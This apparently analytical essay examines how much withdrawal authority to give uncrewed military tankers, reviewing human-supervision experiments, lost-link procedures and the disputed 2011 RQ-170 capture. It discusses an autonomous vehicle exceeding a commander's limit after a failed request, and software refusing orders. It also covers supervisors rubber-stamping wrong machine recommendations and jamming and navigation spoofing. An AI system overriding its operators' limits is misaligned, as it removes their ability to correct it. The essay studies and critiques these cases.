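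Withdrawal can still do harm. In the opening example, the tanker's departure would put four pilots in the sea. A commander can sensibly decide how much to delegate by considering who would be hurt if the software were wrong, which changes during a support aircraft's flight. While nobody is waiting for fuel, a mistaken withdrawal wastes a few hours of flying, and the commander can delegate the decision with little worry. When fighters are on their way with thirty minutes of fuel, the commander should go back to requiring consent if there is time, or to a veto window long enough for a person to use. If there isn't time for either, the best remaining option is delegation with the higher threshold.

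### May the software refuse an order to stay?

The opposite conflict arises when a person orders the tanker to stay and the software calculates that it should leave. A human crew's objection to that order would carry a moral weight that the software's calculation can't, because the crew's lives would be at stake. Jobe saw the lack of a crew as one of the attractions of uncrewed aircraft. At some point in air combat, he said, somebody has to decide for or against their own survival, which is not "a very good position to put a human American pilot into". Letting the software refuse an order to stay so that the aircraft survives would give up that advantage.

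Hepworth and colleagues cite some evidence about how troops would react to machines giving orders. In a study by Lushenko and Sparrow, American military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams directed by the machines.

Yet in its central story, *Meaningful Human Command* endorses a machine exceeding its limits. An uncrewed ground vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander has told it to stay concealed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request that fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

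Hepworth and colleagues present this as the disciplined initiative that an officer would want from a good subordinate. But they wrote both the rule and the outcome, and if the soldier had died on the detour, the same act would look like a machine ignoring its orders. The same problem applies to the tanker. Software told to stay until the fighters had refuelled could lose its link, infer that the commander's deeper purpose was to preserve the tanker for later missions, and leave. It could just as well infer that the purpose was to save the pilots, and stay past a limit meant to be absolute. A commander who gives several limits therefore has to mark which ones the software may exceed.

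Some apparent refusals are only checks on the order. An enemy could send a false order to stay, so the software is not disobeying when it rejects a message that fails authentication. It is also not disobeying when it reports that the tanker will run out of fuel before the time in the order. A genuine order that is out of date is harder to handle. If the battle manager said "stay" before the attackers appeared, the software should report the new danger and ask whether the order still stands, since 120 seconds of warning leaves time to ask once.

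Somebody has to decide beforehand what the aircraft should do if nobody answers that question, and the simplest way is to include it in the order. The battle manager could tell the tanker to stay until the second fighter has its fuel, or for twenty minutes, unless the estimated risk for the next ten minutes passes 50 per cent. If the tanker leaves because the risk has passed that limit, it is following the order. A commander who is willing to lose the aircraft can set the limit at 100 per cent. That rarely makes sense for a tanker, but it might for a radar aircraft whose warnings reach the fighters until it is hit.

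## Checking whether human supervisors can do the job

A commander can specify in advance what the tanker should do if nobody answers, but requiring human consent or allowing a human veto still relies on someone to notice the warning, understand it and act in time. Researchers have tested how well people do this in simulators and with small drones. In several of the experiments, at least half the participants missed the problem or accepted a wrong report from the software.

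### Early comparisons of consent and veto

Ruff and colleagues published two of the first experiments, in 2002 and 2004, in which one person supervised up to four simulated aircraft. They compared manual control with the consent and veto arrangements, which researchers call management by consent and management by exception. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports that consent produced the best performance and awareness in the first study, but that there was no difference in the second.

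Cummings and Mitchell then ran their own test. Twelve people, a mix of students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Each person worked with one of four levels of software help. At the highest level, the aircraft armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action, which they had up to 30 seconds to do. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with thirteen.

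Operators destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. People with the veto made more of these mistakes than people at the two middle levels, and Cummings and Mitchell suspected that they had become complacent. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the people working manually, who had no software to trust, did badly too. With only three people at each level, the experiment can't show whether a veto makes operators careless, though it gives much clearer evidence that a heavy workload does harm.

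The level closest to consent scored worst in the busy sessions, contrary to Ruff's first result. Its display highlighted future periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, and suggested schedule changes. Operators treated forecasts for fifteen minutes ahead as if they were as reliable as those for the next five, and kept asking for later attack times, which added to their work. This display, rather than consent itself, probably caused the poor score. A display that forecasts threats to a tanker could distract its pilot in the same way.

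Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, examined whether people understand what they approve. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automated systems carried it out in an unsuitable way. The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the software go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the software did more than they expected. A tanker pilot could similarly approve a short move away from a threat without noticing that the new route also cancels the next refuelling.

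*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they preferred automation that acts only with their consent. When time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical, their preference shifted towards automation that acts unless they veto it. More than three quarters said that automation had surprised them at some point.

A supervisor who uses a veto early may cancel a sensible action before the evidence is clear, while one who waits may be too late. Dekker and Woods explored this dilemma with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They used the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would handle only the exceptions. For a threatened tanker, which mistake is safer depends on who needs fuel, so the pilot can't rely on always stepping in early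 or always waiting.

### Noticing a problem without being told

In the early studies, the software usually alerted people when there was something to decide. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes a more recent simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center that shows what can happen when the software doesn't alert them. Ten certified drone pilots each flew four trials of about 15 minutes, supervising four small drones that were mapping a wildfire. In two trials, one drone's battery started to drain unusually fast, and in the other two, the weather reduced visibility for all four drones. The usual remedy was to send the affected drones back to base, so the task was a civilian form of withdrawal.

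In half the trials, the pilots had a software assistant. It displayed the risk to the mission as a number from 0 to 100, reported changes in a chat window, and recommended an action once the risk reached 50. Without it, the pilots had the same map, timeline and menu of actions but had to spot the problem themselves.

| Problem | Assistant | Pilots who acted | Average time from the start of the problem to the first command |
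|---|---|---|---|
| One battery draining | Off | 2 of 10 | 78 s |
| One battery draining | On | 10 of 10 | 43 s (five recorded times) |
| Poor visibility for all four drones | Off | 5 of 10 | 67 s |
| Poor visibility for all four drones | On | 10 of 10 | 34 s |

The averages leave out pilots who never acted, so they make performance without the assistant look better than it was. The paper reports no significant difference in objective performance, which is odd given how many pilots acted in each condition. For the battery problem, eight pilots acted only when they had the assistant, and none acted only when they didn't. If the assistant made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. The evidence is weaker for poor visibility, because only five pilots acted in one condition but not the other.

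The pilots rated their awareness almost the same with the assistant (27.3 on a scale that goes up to 46) as without it (27.4), even though they missed 13 of 20 problems without it. Their ratings of workload and trust hardly changed either. After the trials without the assistant, seven of the ten pilots said that the displays had given them the information they needed. Eight of the ten had missed the failing battery, so at least five of the seven satisfied pilots had missed it. A unit therefore can't find out whether its operators would notice a threat by asking them how aware they felt.

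With the assistant, pilots took about 30 seconds on average to respond to poor visibility. The earlier time budget allowed 30 seconds just for taking in a warning, whereas the NASA figure also includes choosing an action. The spread in response times matters more than the average, because the hypothetical tanker had only 70 seconds between the software's warning and the latest moment to start its turn. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 37 seconds, so at least one pilot almost certainly took more than a minute.

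### Approving whatever the software proposes

All but one of the NASA pilots followed the assistant's recommendations in both trials, and the other pilot acted before the recommendation arrived. Half the pilots gave the first command without previewing it. The researchers had scripted the assistant to be right every time, so a pilot who approved everything without reading it would have had a perfect score.

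An experimenter has to include some wrong recommendations to detect this failure, and count how often operators reject them. Operators who are checking will approve most of the good recommendations and reject most of the bad ones. If the approval rate is about the same for both, the operators are approving without checking. Very fast approvals, or approvals by operators who never opened the supporting evidence, suggest the same problem.

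*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) did include mistakes. The researchers showed people 90-second recordings of four drones on a search mission. The drones changed their behaviour without asking and displayed an explanation, such as "mist detected, flying lower and slower". Some of the explanations were false. The researchers analysed answers from 78 online workers with no drone expertise, who each watched one of five videos, and from seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

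In one video, a drone misidentified an object on the ground as a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experts believed the identification. The online workers correctly answered 23 per cent of the questions about the state of the mission, compared with 62.5 per cent for a video in which a single drone accurately reported mist.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to agree with the software. Their results don't quite support this, because every video came with an explanation, so they had no comparison group. Some of the agreement also has a less worrying reason, which is that deferring to the software is reasonable when someone can't tell from the drone's camera picture whether it is right. About four fifths of the workers who saw the false person checked that picture or wanted to, but difficulty recognising objects on video was by far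 the most common complaint about that recording. A tanker pilot looking at a distant radar contact would have even less to check the software against.

When two drones reported events at once, 64 per cent of workers understood both events if the explanations were short, and 48 per cent if they were detailed. If the five groups were about the same size, that is a difference of two or three people, and the short and detailed explanations appeared in different videos. The result still fits the workers' complaints that everything happened too fast. Short explanations helped people follow what the drones were doing, but noticing that a drone is wrong is a different skill.

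Another remedy was to put camera images inside the explanation box, so that people could check the software's claim without searching the screen. Some workers then looked at those images instead of the live video. This saved time, but they were judging the claim by pictures the software had chosen. A withdrawal display could have the same weakness if it showed only the radar readings that triggered the alarm.

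*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews several years of simulator experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, including some that varied how much of the work the software did. In one, software planned new routes for the aircraft, and people who had left most of the work to it missed a bad route that came after a run of good ones. The software's reliability had less effect on people who did more of the planning themselves.

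The laboratory therefore tested a system that took over more of an image-checking task when the operator was struggling and handed work back when the operator was doing well. Performance was better than with a fixed level of automation. But the first version rarely handed work back, because people performed better with more help and so seldom met the conditions for reducing it. The researchers then relaxed those conditions. Operators spent more time doing the work themselves, and both speed and accuracy still improved.

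Why this worked is uncertain. In a later test with 24 people, the level of help changed with performance for some and by the clock for others, and the two groups performed about equally well. The benefit may come from the change making people more alert, rather than from matching the help to their needs. If so, a unit could get most of it more cheaply by varying the work at intervals.

In another experiment, operators chose the level of automation themselves. They became slightly better at noticing unexpected changes on the screen but took slightly longer over the images. The most extraverted people tended to choose the veto arrangement, while less extraverted people preferred to give consent. If tanker pilots had the same choice, whether the aircraft left without an answer could depend on the personality of the pilot on shift.

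### Ignoring warnings after false alarms

People may also stop responding to software that has been wrong too often. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and it is the disuse that Larwood and colleagues warned about. When this happens, people act on a smaller share of real warnings, or take longer to act, after a series of false ones. An experimenter needs to measure both, because an operator who takes ten seconds longer but still catches every real threat has become careful, which may be acceptable if the aircraft has ten seconds to spare.

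In the Air Force laboratory's first experiment with its route-planning software, people supervising one or three aircraft took longer to finish when automation was high, because they spent time checking a planner they knew to be imperfect. More automation would therefore not necessarily speed up a tanker's withdrawal if the pilot had learned to doubt it.

The NASA and Notre Dame experiments provide little evidence about how repeated false alarms affect supervisors. The NASA assistant never gave a false alarm. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's online workers each saw only one video, so they had no chance to tire of mistakes. An experiment on tanker withdrawal would need to run for many sessions with a realistic proportion of false alarms, calculated in a later section.

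Both teams built features that might help. The NASA assistant displayed a risk score that rose and fell gradually, with a graph of the previous four minutes, so a pilot could watch a problem develop before the assistant recommended anything. Pilots could also type "why" to see its reasons, though several would have preferred to see them without asking. A false recommendation at a score of 52 might damage trust less than a false siren would, but the experiment did not test this.

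Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's software gave a full explanation only when a drone was unsure of its own decision. This gives operators fewer messages to read and directs their attention to doubtful cases. The method fails when the drone is confident and wrong. In the video with two short explanations, one drone reported mist that wasn't there and was confident enough to leave out the detail. Only two of the seven experts caught the mistake. An enemy trying to fool a tanker's software would aim to cause this kind of confident error.

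### Catching up after looking elsewhere

An operator who trusts the software the right amount may still be looking at another aircraft when the warning comes. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one overloaded operator tried to watch all four aircraft at once and left one circling for nearly five minutes before he realised it had stopped following its plan. He missed six targets and sent an aircraft through a dangerous area. Another concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Cummings and Mitchell think the second strategy is better, although it means that two aircraft get little attention. That may be acceptable when the result is a missed target, but a tanker may need its operator during the few minutes when nobody is watching it.

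In the search videos, most of the online workers also did not check the second drone. When two drones reported events at the same time, only about a fifth of the workers looked at both camera pictures.

Experimenters can measure slow recovery by timing the operator's first correct action after switching attention to an aircraft, and comparing that with the time taken when the operator was already watching it. They can also freeze the simulation and ask the operator what is happening, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang did by pausing their videos. Freezing tests what the operator knows at that moment, but a unit setting a time budget most needs the timed measure, because it shows whether the operator can act on that knowledge soon enough.

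Normally, when an operator switches from one aircraft's camera to another's, the picture changes at once and the operator has to work out where the new camera is pointing. The Air Force laboratory tried a display that instead pulled back to a high view and then descended to the new camera over several seconds. Ruff and Calhoun report that people then made better decisions about where to move the camera, even though they had to wait for the picture. The results favoured letting the operator control the high view rather than automating the whole movement. The fully automatic version took 7.5 seconds, which a tanker with two minutes of warning would probably have time for.

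A simpler remedy is an alert that identifies the aircraft in trouble. In one of the search videos, a drone had a mechanical failure, and a blinking icon showed that it needed manual control. Six of the seven experts understood and said they would have taken over. There was no version without the icon, so its effect is unknown. The NASA results are better evidence for alerts, since the same pilots worked with and without them, and the number who dealt with the battery problem rose from two to ten. But the assistant also gave the pilots instructions, so the alerts alone may not account for the whole increase.

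Operators returning to an aircraft also have to remember what it will do by itself. In the Air Force laboratory's simulator, people assigned jobs to aircraft and then planned the routes. They worked faster when the software automated both tasks to a similar degree than when it automated one heavily and left most of the other to them. Similar levels of automation again worked better in a repeat with a heavier workload, and Ruff and Calhoun think people lost track of how much the software was doing when the levels differed.

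This could be dangerous for withdrawal. Suppose a tanker avoids storms unless the pilot vetoes the new route, but withdraws from an enemy only if the pilot consents. A pilot who has just watched it turn away from a storm may expect it to turn away from a fighter too, and so not give the approval the software is waiting for. Using the same arrangement for both would prevent that mistake. If the unit has good reasons to keep them different, the warning should state what the tanker will do if the pilot does nothing.

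### How well the results apply to a tanker under attack

These experiments did not test military crews doing their usual job. The NASA pilots averaged 115 hours of civil drone flying and reported no military flight time. Experienced tanker operators would know their displays better and might notice more. But something went wrong in every 15-minute NASA trial, and the pilots had trained that day on the menu of emergency actions. A tanker pilot may watch an empty sky for weeks before a real attack. I am inclined to expect worse vigilance on station than in the simulator, but these experiments can't confirm it.

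Cummings and Mitchell's task was closer to war, because the enemy could hit the aircraft in some areas and operators lost points when that happened. But the operators were trying to complete attacks on schedule, and did not have to weigh an aircraft's survival against the needs of people who depended on it.

Field trials are more realistic than simulator studies, but they are hard to make large enough. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) reports early results from certified pilots flying drones between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in upstate New York. As the drones became more autonomous, they kept closer to their planned routes, while the pilots' performance and awareness changed little. The study had few pilots, who were similar to one another, and few highly autonomous flights, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The flights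 were also routine deliveries, in which pilots seldom have to decide anything within two minutes.

A civil rescue mission is closer to the withdrawal decision. Most drones return to their launch point automatically when the battery runs low. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a design that lets a person forbid this return while the drone is doing something critical. In one case, drawn from discussions with the US Navy, a drone finds someone who has fallen overboard and no other help is near. The software cancels the return by itself, and the drone eventually lands in the water to mark the place. A person can overrule the software and bring the drone home.

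The drone's operator faces the tanker's problem on a small scale, since saving the aircraft means leaving someone who needs it. The paper sets out requirements but does not test how well people make this choice. Researchers could test this cheaply in a simulator by varying how soon the rescue boat will arrive and whether the operator is busy with other drones. Adding an attacker would make the test more like the tanker's case.

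### Whether people risk an empty aircraft more readily

None of the experiments above compares the same decision with and without a crew on board. The wargames described earlier varied whether the aircraft had a crew, but they tested how groups respond after an enemy shoots an aircraft down, not how long an operator will leave one in danger.

A direct experiment would show all operators the same approaching aircraft, tell half of them that the tanker has a crew and the other half that it is empty, and record when each operator orders the tanker to leave. Operators could reasonably keep an empty tanker in place longer, because there is less to lose. Under the earlier formula, if a crew doubled the value of what was at stake, a tanker on routine support should leave when the risk reaches 1 per cent with a crew and 2 per cent without. An operator who waited until the risk to an empty tanker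 reached 5 per cent would be taking more risk than the formula allows.

The researchers should also ask each operator to estimate the chance of an attack. If the estimates are the same for both tankers, operators are accepting more risk with the uncrewed one, and a commander can decide how much extra risk to allow. If the estimates are lower for the uncrewed tanker, operators are misjudging the danger, and changing the threshold won't correct that. The remedy would be to have someone estimate the threat without knowing whether the tanker has a crew.

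## Setting what the aircraft does when it loses its link

Even an alert operator can't help an aircraft that no longer receives commands. The aircraft then follows instructions that people usually load before take-off. Civil regulators call these instructions a lost-link procedure, and US Air Force crews call the version on their Predators and Reapers the emergency mission.

### From the first silence to the landing

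The link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which carries back its position, condition and video. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from America's civil aviation regulator to its air traffic controllers, counts the failure of either as a lost link. But an aircraft that has lost only its downlink still receives commands, so it may not start its lost-link procedure. The crew, who can no longer see what the aircraft is doing, may have to cut the uplink to trigger the procedure.

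In 2017, a Reaper crew lost the downlink from their aircraft as it came in to land. According to U.S. Air Force investigators, another Reaper, transmitting on high power from the ground, drowned out the signal. Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018) reports that the crew cut the uplink about a minute later, as the emergency procedure required.

The crew of a Predator wrongly assumed that the uplink and downlink had both failed and that the aircraft was flying its emergency mission. The U.S. Air Force later found that the uplink had come back while the throttle at the control station was still set to idle. The Predator followed that setting and descended until it hit the ground.

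Once the aircraft has detected the loss, it normally waits before doing anything drastic. Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024) gives the sequence for a small American drone:

1. The drone tries to reconnect and starts a timer, which the operator can set.
2. While the timer runs, it carries on with any automated task, or hovers if the pilot was flying it by hand.
3. When the timer runs out, it begins the return that the operator chose before the flight.
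4. It lands by itself at the return location.

A large aircraft can't hover or land in a field, so its procedure needs more detail. The FAA's minimum is a route, points to circle at, altitudes, communications procedures, and places to end the flight deliberately if nobody can recover the aircraft. Many aircraft also transmit code 7400 to alert controllers that the pilot has lost control. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, controllers then look up the procedure for that flight and coordinate to let the aircraft follow it.

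The timer's length matters more for a threatened tanker than for a small drone. If the timer is too short, every brief dropout ends the mission. If it is two minutes and the link fails just as an attack begins, the tanker in the earlier example waits through all 120 seconds of its warning. The timer should therefore delay only the routine response, and a sign of attack should override it.

### Missing, outdated and damaged instructions

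A lost-link procedure only helps if it has been loaded onto the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a Reaper with an electrical fault. Its pilot set it to circle over water near a vessel, but then the battery gave out and the link failed. Because the crew had not set an emergency mission to bring the aircraft back, it kept circling for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel. Investigators concluded that the right emergency mission would have saved it.

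In the 2017 accident, the crew tried to send the Reaper an updated emergency mission before landing, but the update never got through. When they cut the uplink, the aircraft flew away from the airfield. A tanker's instructions would need updating much more often, because the consequences of its leaving change whenever fighters arrive or finish refuelling. Each update has to travel over the link that the enemy may be about to jam. The crew should have the aircraft send back a copy of its stored instructions after every change, and should give each instruction an expiry time.

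Expiry times don't protect against faults on board. According to the U.S. Air Force, failing computer memory probably corrupted one Predator's emergency mission, and the aircraft flew towards the wrong waypoint and crashed. In June 2015, a fuel leak on another Predator caught fire and damaged both the data link and the flight controls. The Air Force found that this aircraft could not have flown its lost-link route. A planner who assumes that every aircraft that loses its link will come home is therefore too optimistic, especially when enemy fire may have broken the link.

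The people waiting for the aircraft may not know which of these things has happened. A third Predator lost its link within a minute of a new crew taking their seats, and the U.S. Air Force never found it. Radar controllers and a fighter in the area could not detect it with certainty near its emergency route. The four fighters in the tanker example should therefore have their own plan for a tanker that stops communicating, including how long to look for it before they divert.

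### What each action does for a support aircraft

Most lost-link procedures combine a few basic actions. Two of them, climbing and returning to the last point with a working link, come from work by Usach and Vila that *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) reviews. The right-hand column applies each action to an aircraft that an enemy may be trying to attack.

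| Action | Main reason to choose it | Main drawback under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The link may return, and friendly forces know where to look | The enemy also knows where to look |
| Climb | Height may restore a direct radio connection | It does little about a jammed satellite link, and more radars may see the aircraft |
| Go back to the last point with a link | The link worked there minutes ago | Support may stop, and the jamming may have spread |
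| Return to base | Everyone can predict it | A jammer can empty the station |
| Divert | The home base may be under attack or too far away | The other airfield needs equipment and people to receive the aircraft |
| Continue the task | The supported force keeps its support | Nobody can judge a new threat |

Continuing the mission after losing the link is worth much less for some aircraft than for others. A surveillance aircraft that can't send its pictures gives no immediate help, although it may still record them. An uncrewed radar aircraft has the same problem if its radar data and its commands share one link. A radio relay may keep working if only its control link has failed. A tanker can continue only if it can extend its hose and pass fuel without an operator.

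Air traffic controllers have good reasons to want a predictable return. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) simulated lost links in busy civil airspace. They varied how long controllers waited for the aircraft's new route and how long the aircraft then flew straight before its first turn. When the aircraft flew straight for only two minutes, many controllers had not entered the new route before it turned. They recommend giving controllers the route within two minutes and allowing at least four more minutes before any turn.

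Those six minutes are three times the warning the tanker gets in the earlier example. However, the tanker's station is unlikely to lie in busy civil airspace, which reduces the conflict between the two needs. Its procedure can let it turn away from the threat immediately, then switch to a slow, published route once it is among other traffic.

### One lost link under three rules

Suppose the tanker's link fails twenty minutes before two fighters arrive, and refuelling them takes ten minutes. As in the earlier calculation, the tanker is worth 100 and the next three ten-minute periods of support are worth 2, 2 and 18, or 22 in all. The tanker can pass fuel without its operator, and the example ignores the risk of the flight home. All the figures are invented.

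If the tanker returns at once, the force keeps the 100 and gives up the 22. If it continues and the cause was an ordinary fault, the force ends up with 122. But suppose the enemy jammed the link to prepare an attack, and the attackers destroy an unsupervised tanker six times in ten, before it has passed any fuel. If the tanker continues in that case, the force ends up with an average of 49.

A mixed rule is for the tanker to continue for thirty minutes but leave at any sign of attack, such as a fighter's radar tracking it. Suppose that in ten real attacks the tanker leaves in time in seven, the enemy destroys it in two, and it finishes refuelling in one, for an average of 82. When an ordinary fault has cut the link, the average falls from 122 to 120 if a false sign of attack sends the tanker home one time in ten.

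| Rule | 7% chance of attack | 30% | 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at once | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Continue regardless | 117 | 100 | 79 |
| Continue for thirty minutes, leave on any sign of attack | 117 | 109 | 98 |

The mixed rule is never far from the best choice here. Returning at once is better only when the chance of an attack exceeds about 53 per cent. If no fighters are due, the three periods are worth only 6, and returning at once is better when that chance exceeds about 22 per cent. The result depends heavily on the sensors. If the enemy uses missiles that give no warning, such as the 358, the mixed rule is little better than continuing regardless.

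The time limit is also useful because after thirty minutes the tanker's estimate of the value of staying is a guess. By then the two fighters have their fuel, the tanker has no information about who else might need it, and the danger may have grown.

The figures of 7 and 59 per cent come from a simple estimate of how often jamming precedes an attack. Suppose that in 10,000 hours on station, ordinary faults break the link 200 times and the enemy attacks 20 times, jamming the link first in 16 of those attacks. The aircraft then loses its link 216 times, and 16 of those losses, or about 7 per cent, signal an attack.

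Suppose the tanker has two separate links, such as a satellite link and a direct radio, and both fail together in 5 per cent of the faults but in 90 per cent of the jamming attacks. Both links would then fail in 10 faults and about 14 attacks, so a double failure would mean an attack 59 per cent of the time. A commander could therefore use the mixed rule when one link fails and order a withdrawal when both do. The receiver can provide more evidence, since jamming usually raises radio noise and a broken radio doesn't.

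An enemy who learns this rule can jam both links without attacking. Suppose the tanker takes three hours to fly home, get ready and come back. Five minutes of jamming then deprives the force of 36 units of routine support, and three such episodes do more harm than losing the tanker. A half-hour SLIDE loses only 6 units. Moving away from a jammer also weakens its signal at the aircraft, so the link may return and let a person decide what to do next. A short move back is often a better first response to jamming than a flight home, unless the tanker has other evidence of an attack.

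### The drone that Iran captured in 2011

An aircraft flying home without a link to its crew also depends on its navigation, which an enemy can try to deceive. The best-known claim of such an attack concerns the RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone shaped to be hard to see on radar.

In December 2011, Iran announced that it had brought down an RQ-170, and the United States confirmed losing one, as Cobb reported in *Iran Shoots Down U.S. Drone Amid Evidence of Growing Western Covert Programs*. Iran then showed the largely intact aircraft on television. The Pentagon said that its operators had lost control of it during a flight over western Afghanistan.

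How the aircraft came down is disputed. Iran first claimed to have shot it down. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* later reported a different account from an unnamed engineer who claimed to be working on the captured aircraft. He said that Iranian specialists had jammed its communications, which he described as "where the bird loses its brain" (quoted in Schneier, 2011, *More on the Captured U.S. Drone*). The jamming forced it onto autopilot, he said, and the specialists then fed it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran.

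An unnamed senior American official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous", and other officials insisted that no Iranian weapon or technology had brought the drone down. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, also doubted the story, though he cited the same official. The public dispute is therefore largely between one anonymous engineer and several anonymous officials, and both sides had a reason to mislead. American specialists quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* thought that each of the technical hurdles could be overcome, but many doubted that Iran could have done so.

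The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) raises a more specific objection to the hijacking claim. It says that an RQ-170 that loses its link circles until the link returns and does not land by itself, because wind and traffic vary too much. False signals could then have moved the circle, but not made the aircraft land. The objection is good if this description of the procedure is right, but the real procedure is secret. I think the hijacking claim is unproven and the landing is its weakest part.

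Planners can learn from the case without knowing whether the engineer was right. If he was, a return home that relies only on satellite navigation gives the enemy a second signal to attack. An aircraft can reduce that risk by comparing its satellite position with the position from an inertial system, which tracks movement with on-board sensors and needs no radio signal. If he was wrong and the drone failed, Iran still acquired a nearly complete stealth aircraft to study and later built its own drones to a similar design.

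If a crash had destroyed the RQ-170, the United States would still have lost the aircraft but would have given away much less. After the Reaper's forced landing in 2025, American forces recovered its sensitive equipment before they demolished the rest, according to the U.S. Air Force. They could do so because the crew still had a link and could choose an isolated place to land. Once the link is lost, the crew can't make that choice, and only the lost-link procedure can determine where the aircraft comes down.

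The risk of capture can change the best route home. Suppose a surveillance aircraft is worth 100, and the force would lose another 300 from what an enemy could learn by capturing it intact. A short route over hostile land carries a 2 per cent chance of coming down, and half of those landings leave the aircraft intact, so the average loss per flight is 5. A longer route over deep water raises the chance of coming down to 4 per cent, but nobody could recover the wreck, so the average loss is 4. A planner who counted only lost aircraft would wrongly choose the short route.

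The procedure can also include erasing the aircraft's stored pictures and codes. If the aircraft erases the codes too early, it may be unable to prove its identity and reconnect. The erasure should therefore come late, for example when the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to reach a friendly airfield.

### Software that can change the plan

Engineers call the software that handles such problems a contingency-management system. A mission-management system flies the planned route and carries out the tasks, and the contingency system switches to another plan when something fails. Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, of the German Aerospace Center and the Technical University of Munich, reviewed what these systems can do and what civil cargo drones will need.

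Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish a tactical response, such as steering round a storm, from a strategic one, which changes the mission's goals. If a tanker's link fails, flying to a station further back is tactical, while refuelling the two fighters with the least fuel and sending the other two to an airfield is strategic. The researchers want a system to respond in both ways to changes in the surroundings, in the aircraft's condition, and in whether a goal is still achievable.

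Today's aircraft typically follow preset procedures for each foreseeable fault. These responses are purely tactical. They don't necessarily weigh the aircraft's survival against the success of its mission, and some ignore survival altogether. An operator on the ground normally makes any larger change, but can't do so once the link is lost.

The review divides the missing capability into producing possible plans, ranking them, and carrying one out. For example, if two plans achieve every goal, the system should rank the one that keeps an extra landing site within reach higher. Wu and colleagues had already shown that an onboard computer can balance several criteria, but only along a route to one destination. A tanker that has to refuel four fighters has several goals and may have to give some up.

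The balance depends on the mission. According to the review, a drone delivering to an offshore wind farm would probably favour returning home. An earlier design described in the review allows a deliberate crash into the sea only as a last resort. The choice is harder for a drone carrying disaster relief, because it has more places to land and more people need it. Nobody in these cases is trying to shoot the drone down, and the researchers have yet to build and flight-test their combined system.

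They also argue that losing the operator "should not be a critical issue for highly autonomous operations", as long as the aircraft stays connected to outside sources of information or has sensors good enough to replace them. A jammer near a tanker might cut both connections at once. The tanker could probably still find its way home, but it would no longer receive updates on which aircraft need fuel.

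In *Meaningful Human Command*, a fictional ground vehicle requests a detour. After the request fails, the vehicle sends a second message saying that it has entered a communications dead zone and is going ahead. Hepworth and colleagues describe this as a fail-safe that raises the vehicle's level of autonomy. Lost-link procedures in civil aviation do the reverse by restricting the aircraft to preprogrammed actions.

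The wider freedom might work less well on a tanker than it does in the example. The vehicle's link comes back partway through the detour, so the commander can still stop it, while a jammer may keep a tanker cut off until it lands. The detour also serves the wounded soldier, the only person the mission is for, whereas a tanker's software might have to choose between two groups of pilots. A commander could reasonably let the software choose the tanker's route and height when the link is lost, but have it follow the last instructions people gave on the order in which to refuel aircraft and how much risk to take for them.

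### Whether a preset response is human control

People wrote the procedure, chose its limits and sent the aircraft out, so in one sense they control what it does after the link fails. If the aircraft returns by a fixed route at a fixed height, the software makes no important decision. The people who planned that route may also have considered it more carefully than an operator could in 70 seconds. The same reasoning supports Devitt's advance control directives.

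The opposite answer is that control requires somebody who can notice and correct a mistake. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*, a report on Britain's adoption of the lost-link code, says of an aircraft that has lost its link that "there is no human involved". Such an aircraft is also outside meaningful human control as Hepworth and colleagues define it, because nobody can intervene, however carefully people planned the flight.

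According to their summary of earlier research, definitions of meaningful human control tend to share four requirements: informed and trained operators, a way to intervene in time, a system that behaves predictably in tests, and clear accountability. A good lost-link procedure can meet all of them except intervention. Whether the procedure counts as control depends on whether intervention is essential or only one safeguard among several. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations have moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves more room for judgement exercised beforehand.

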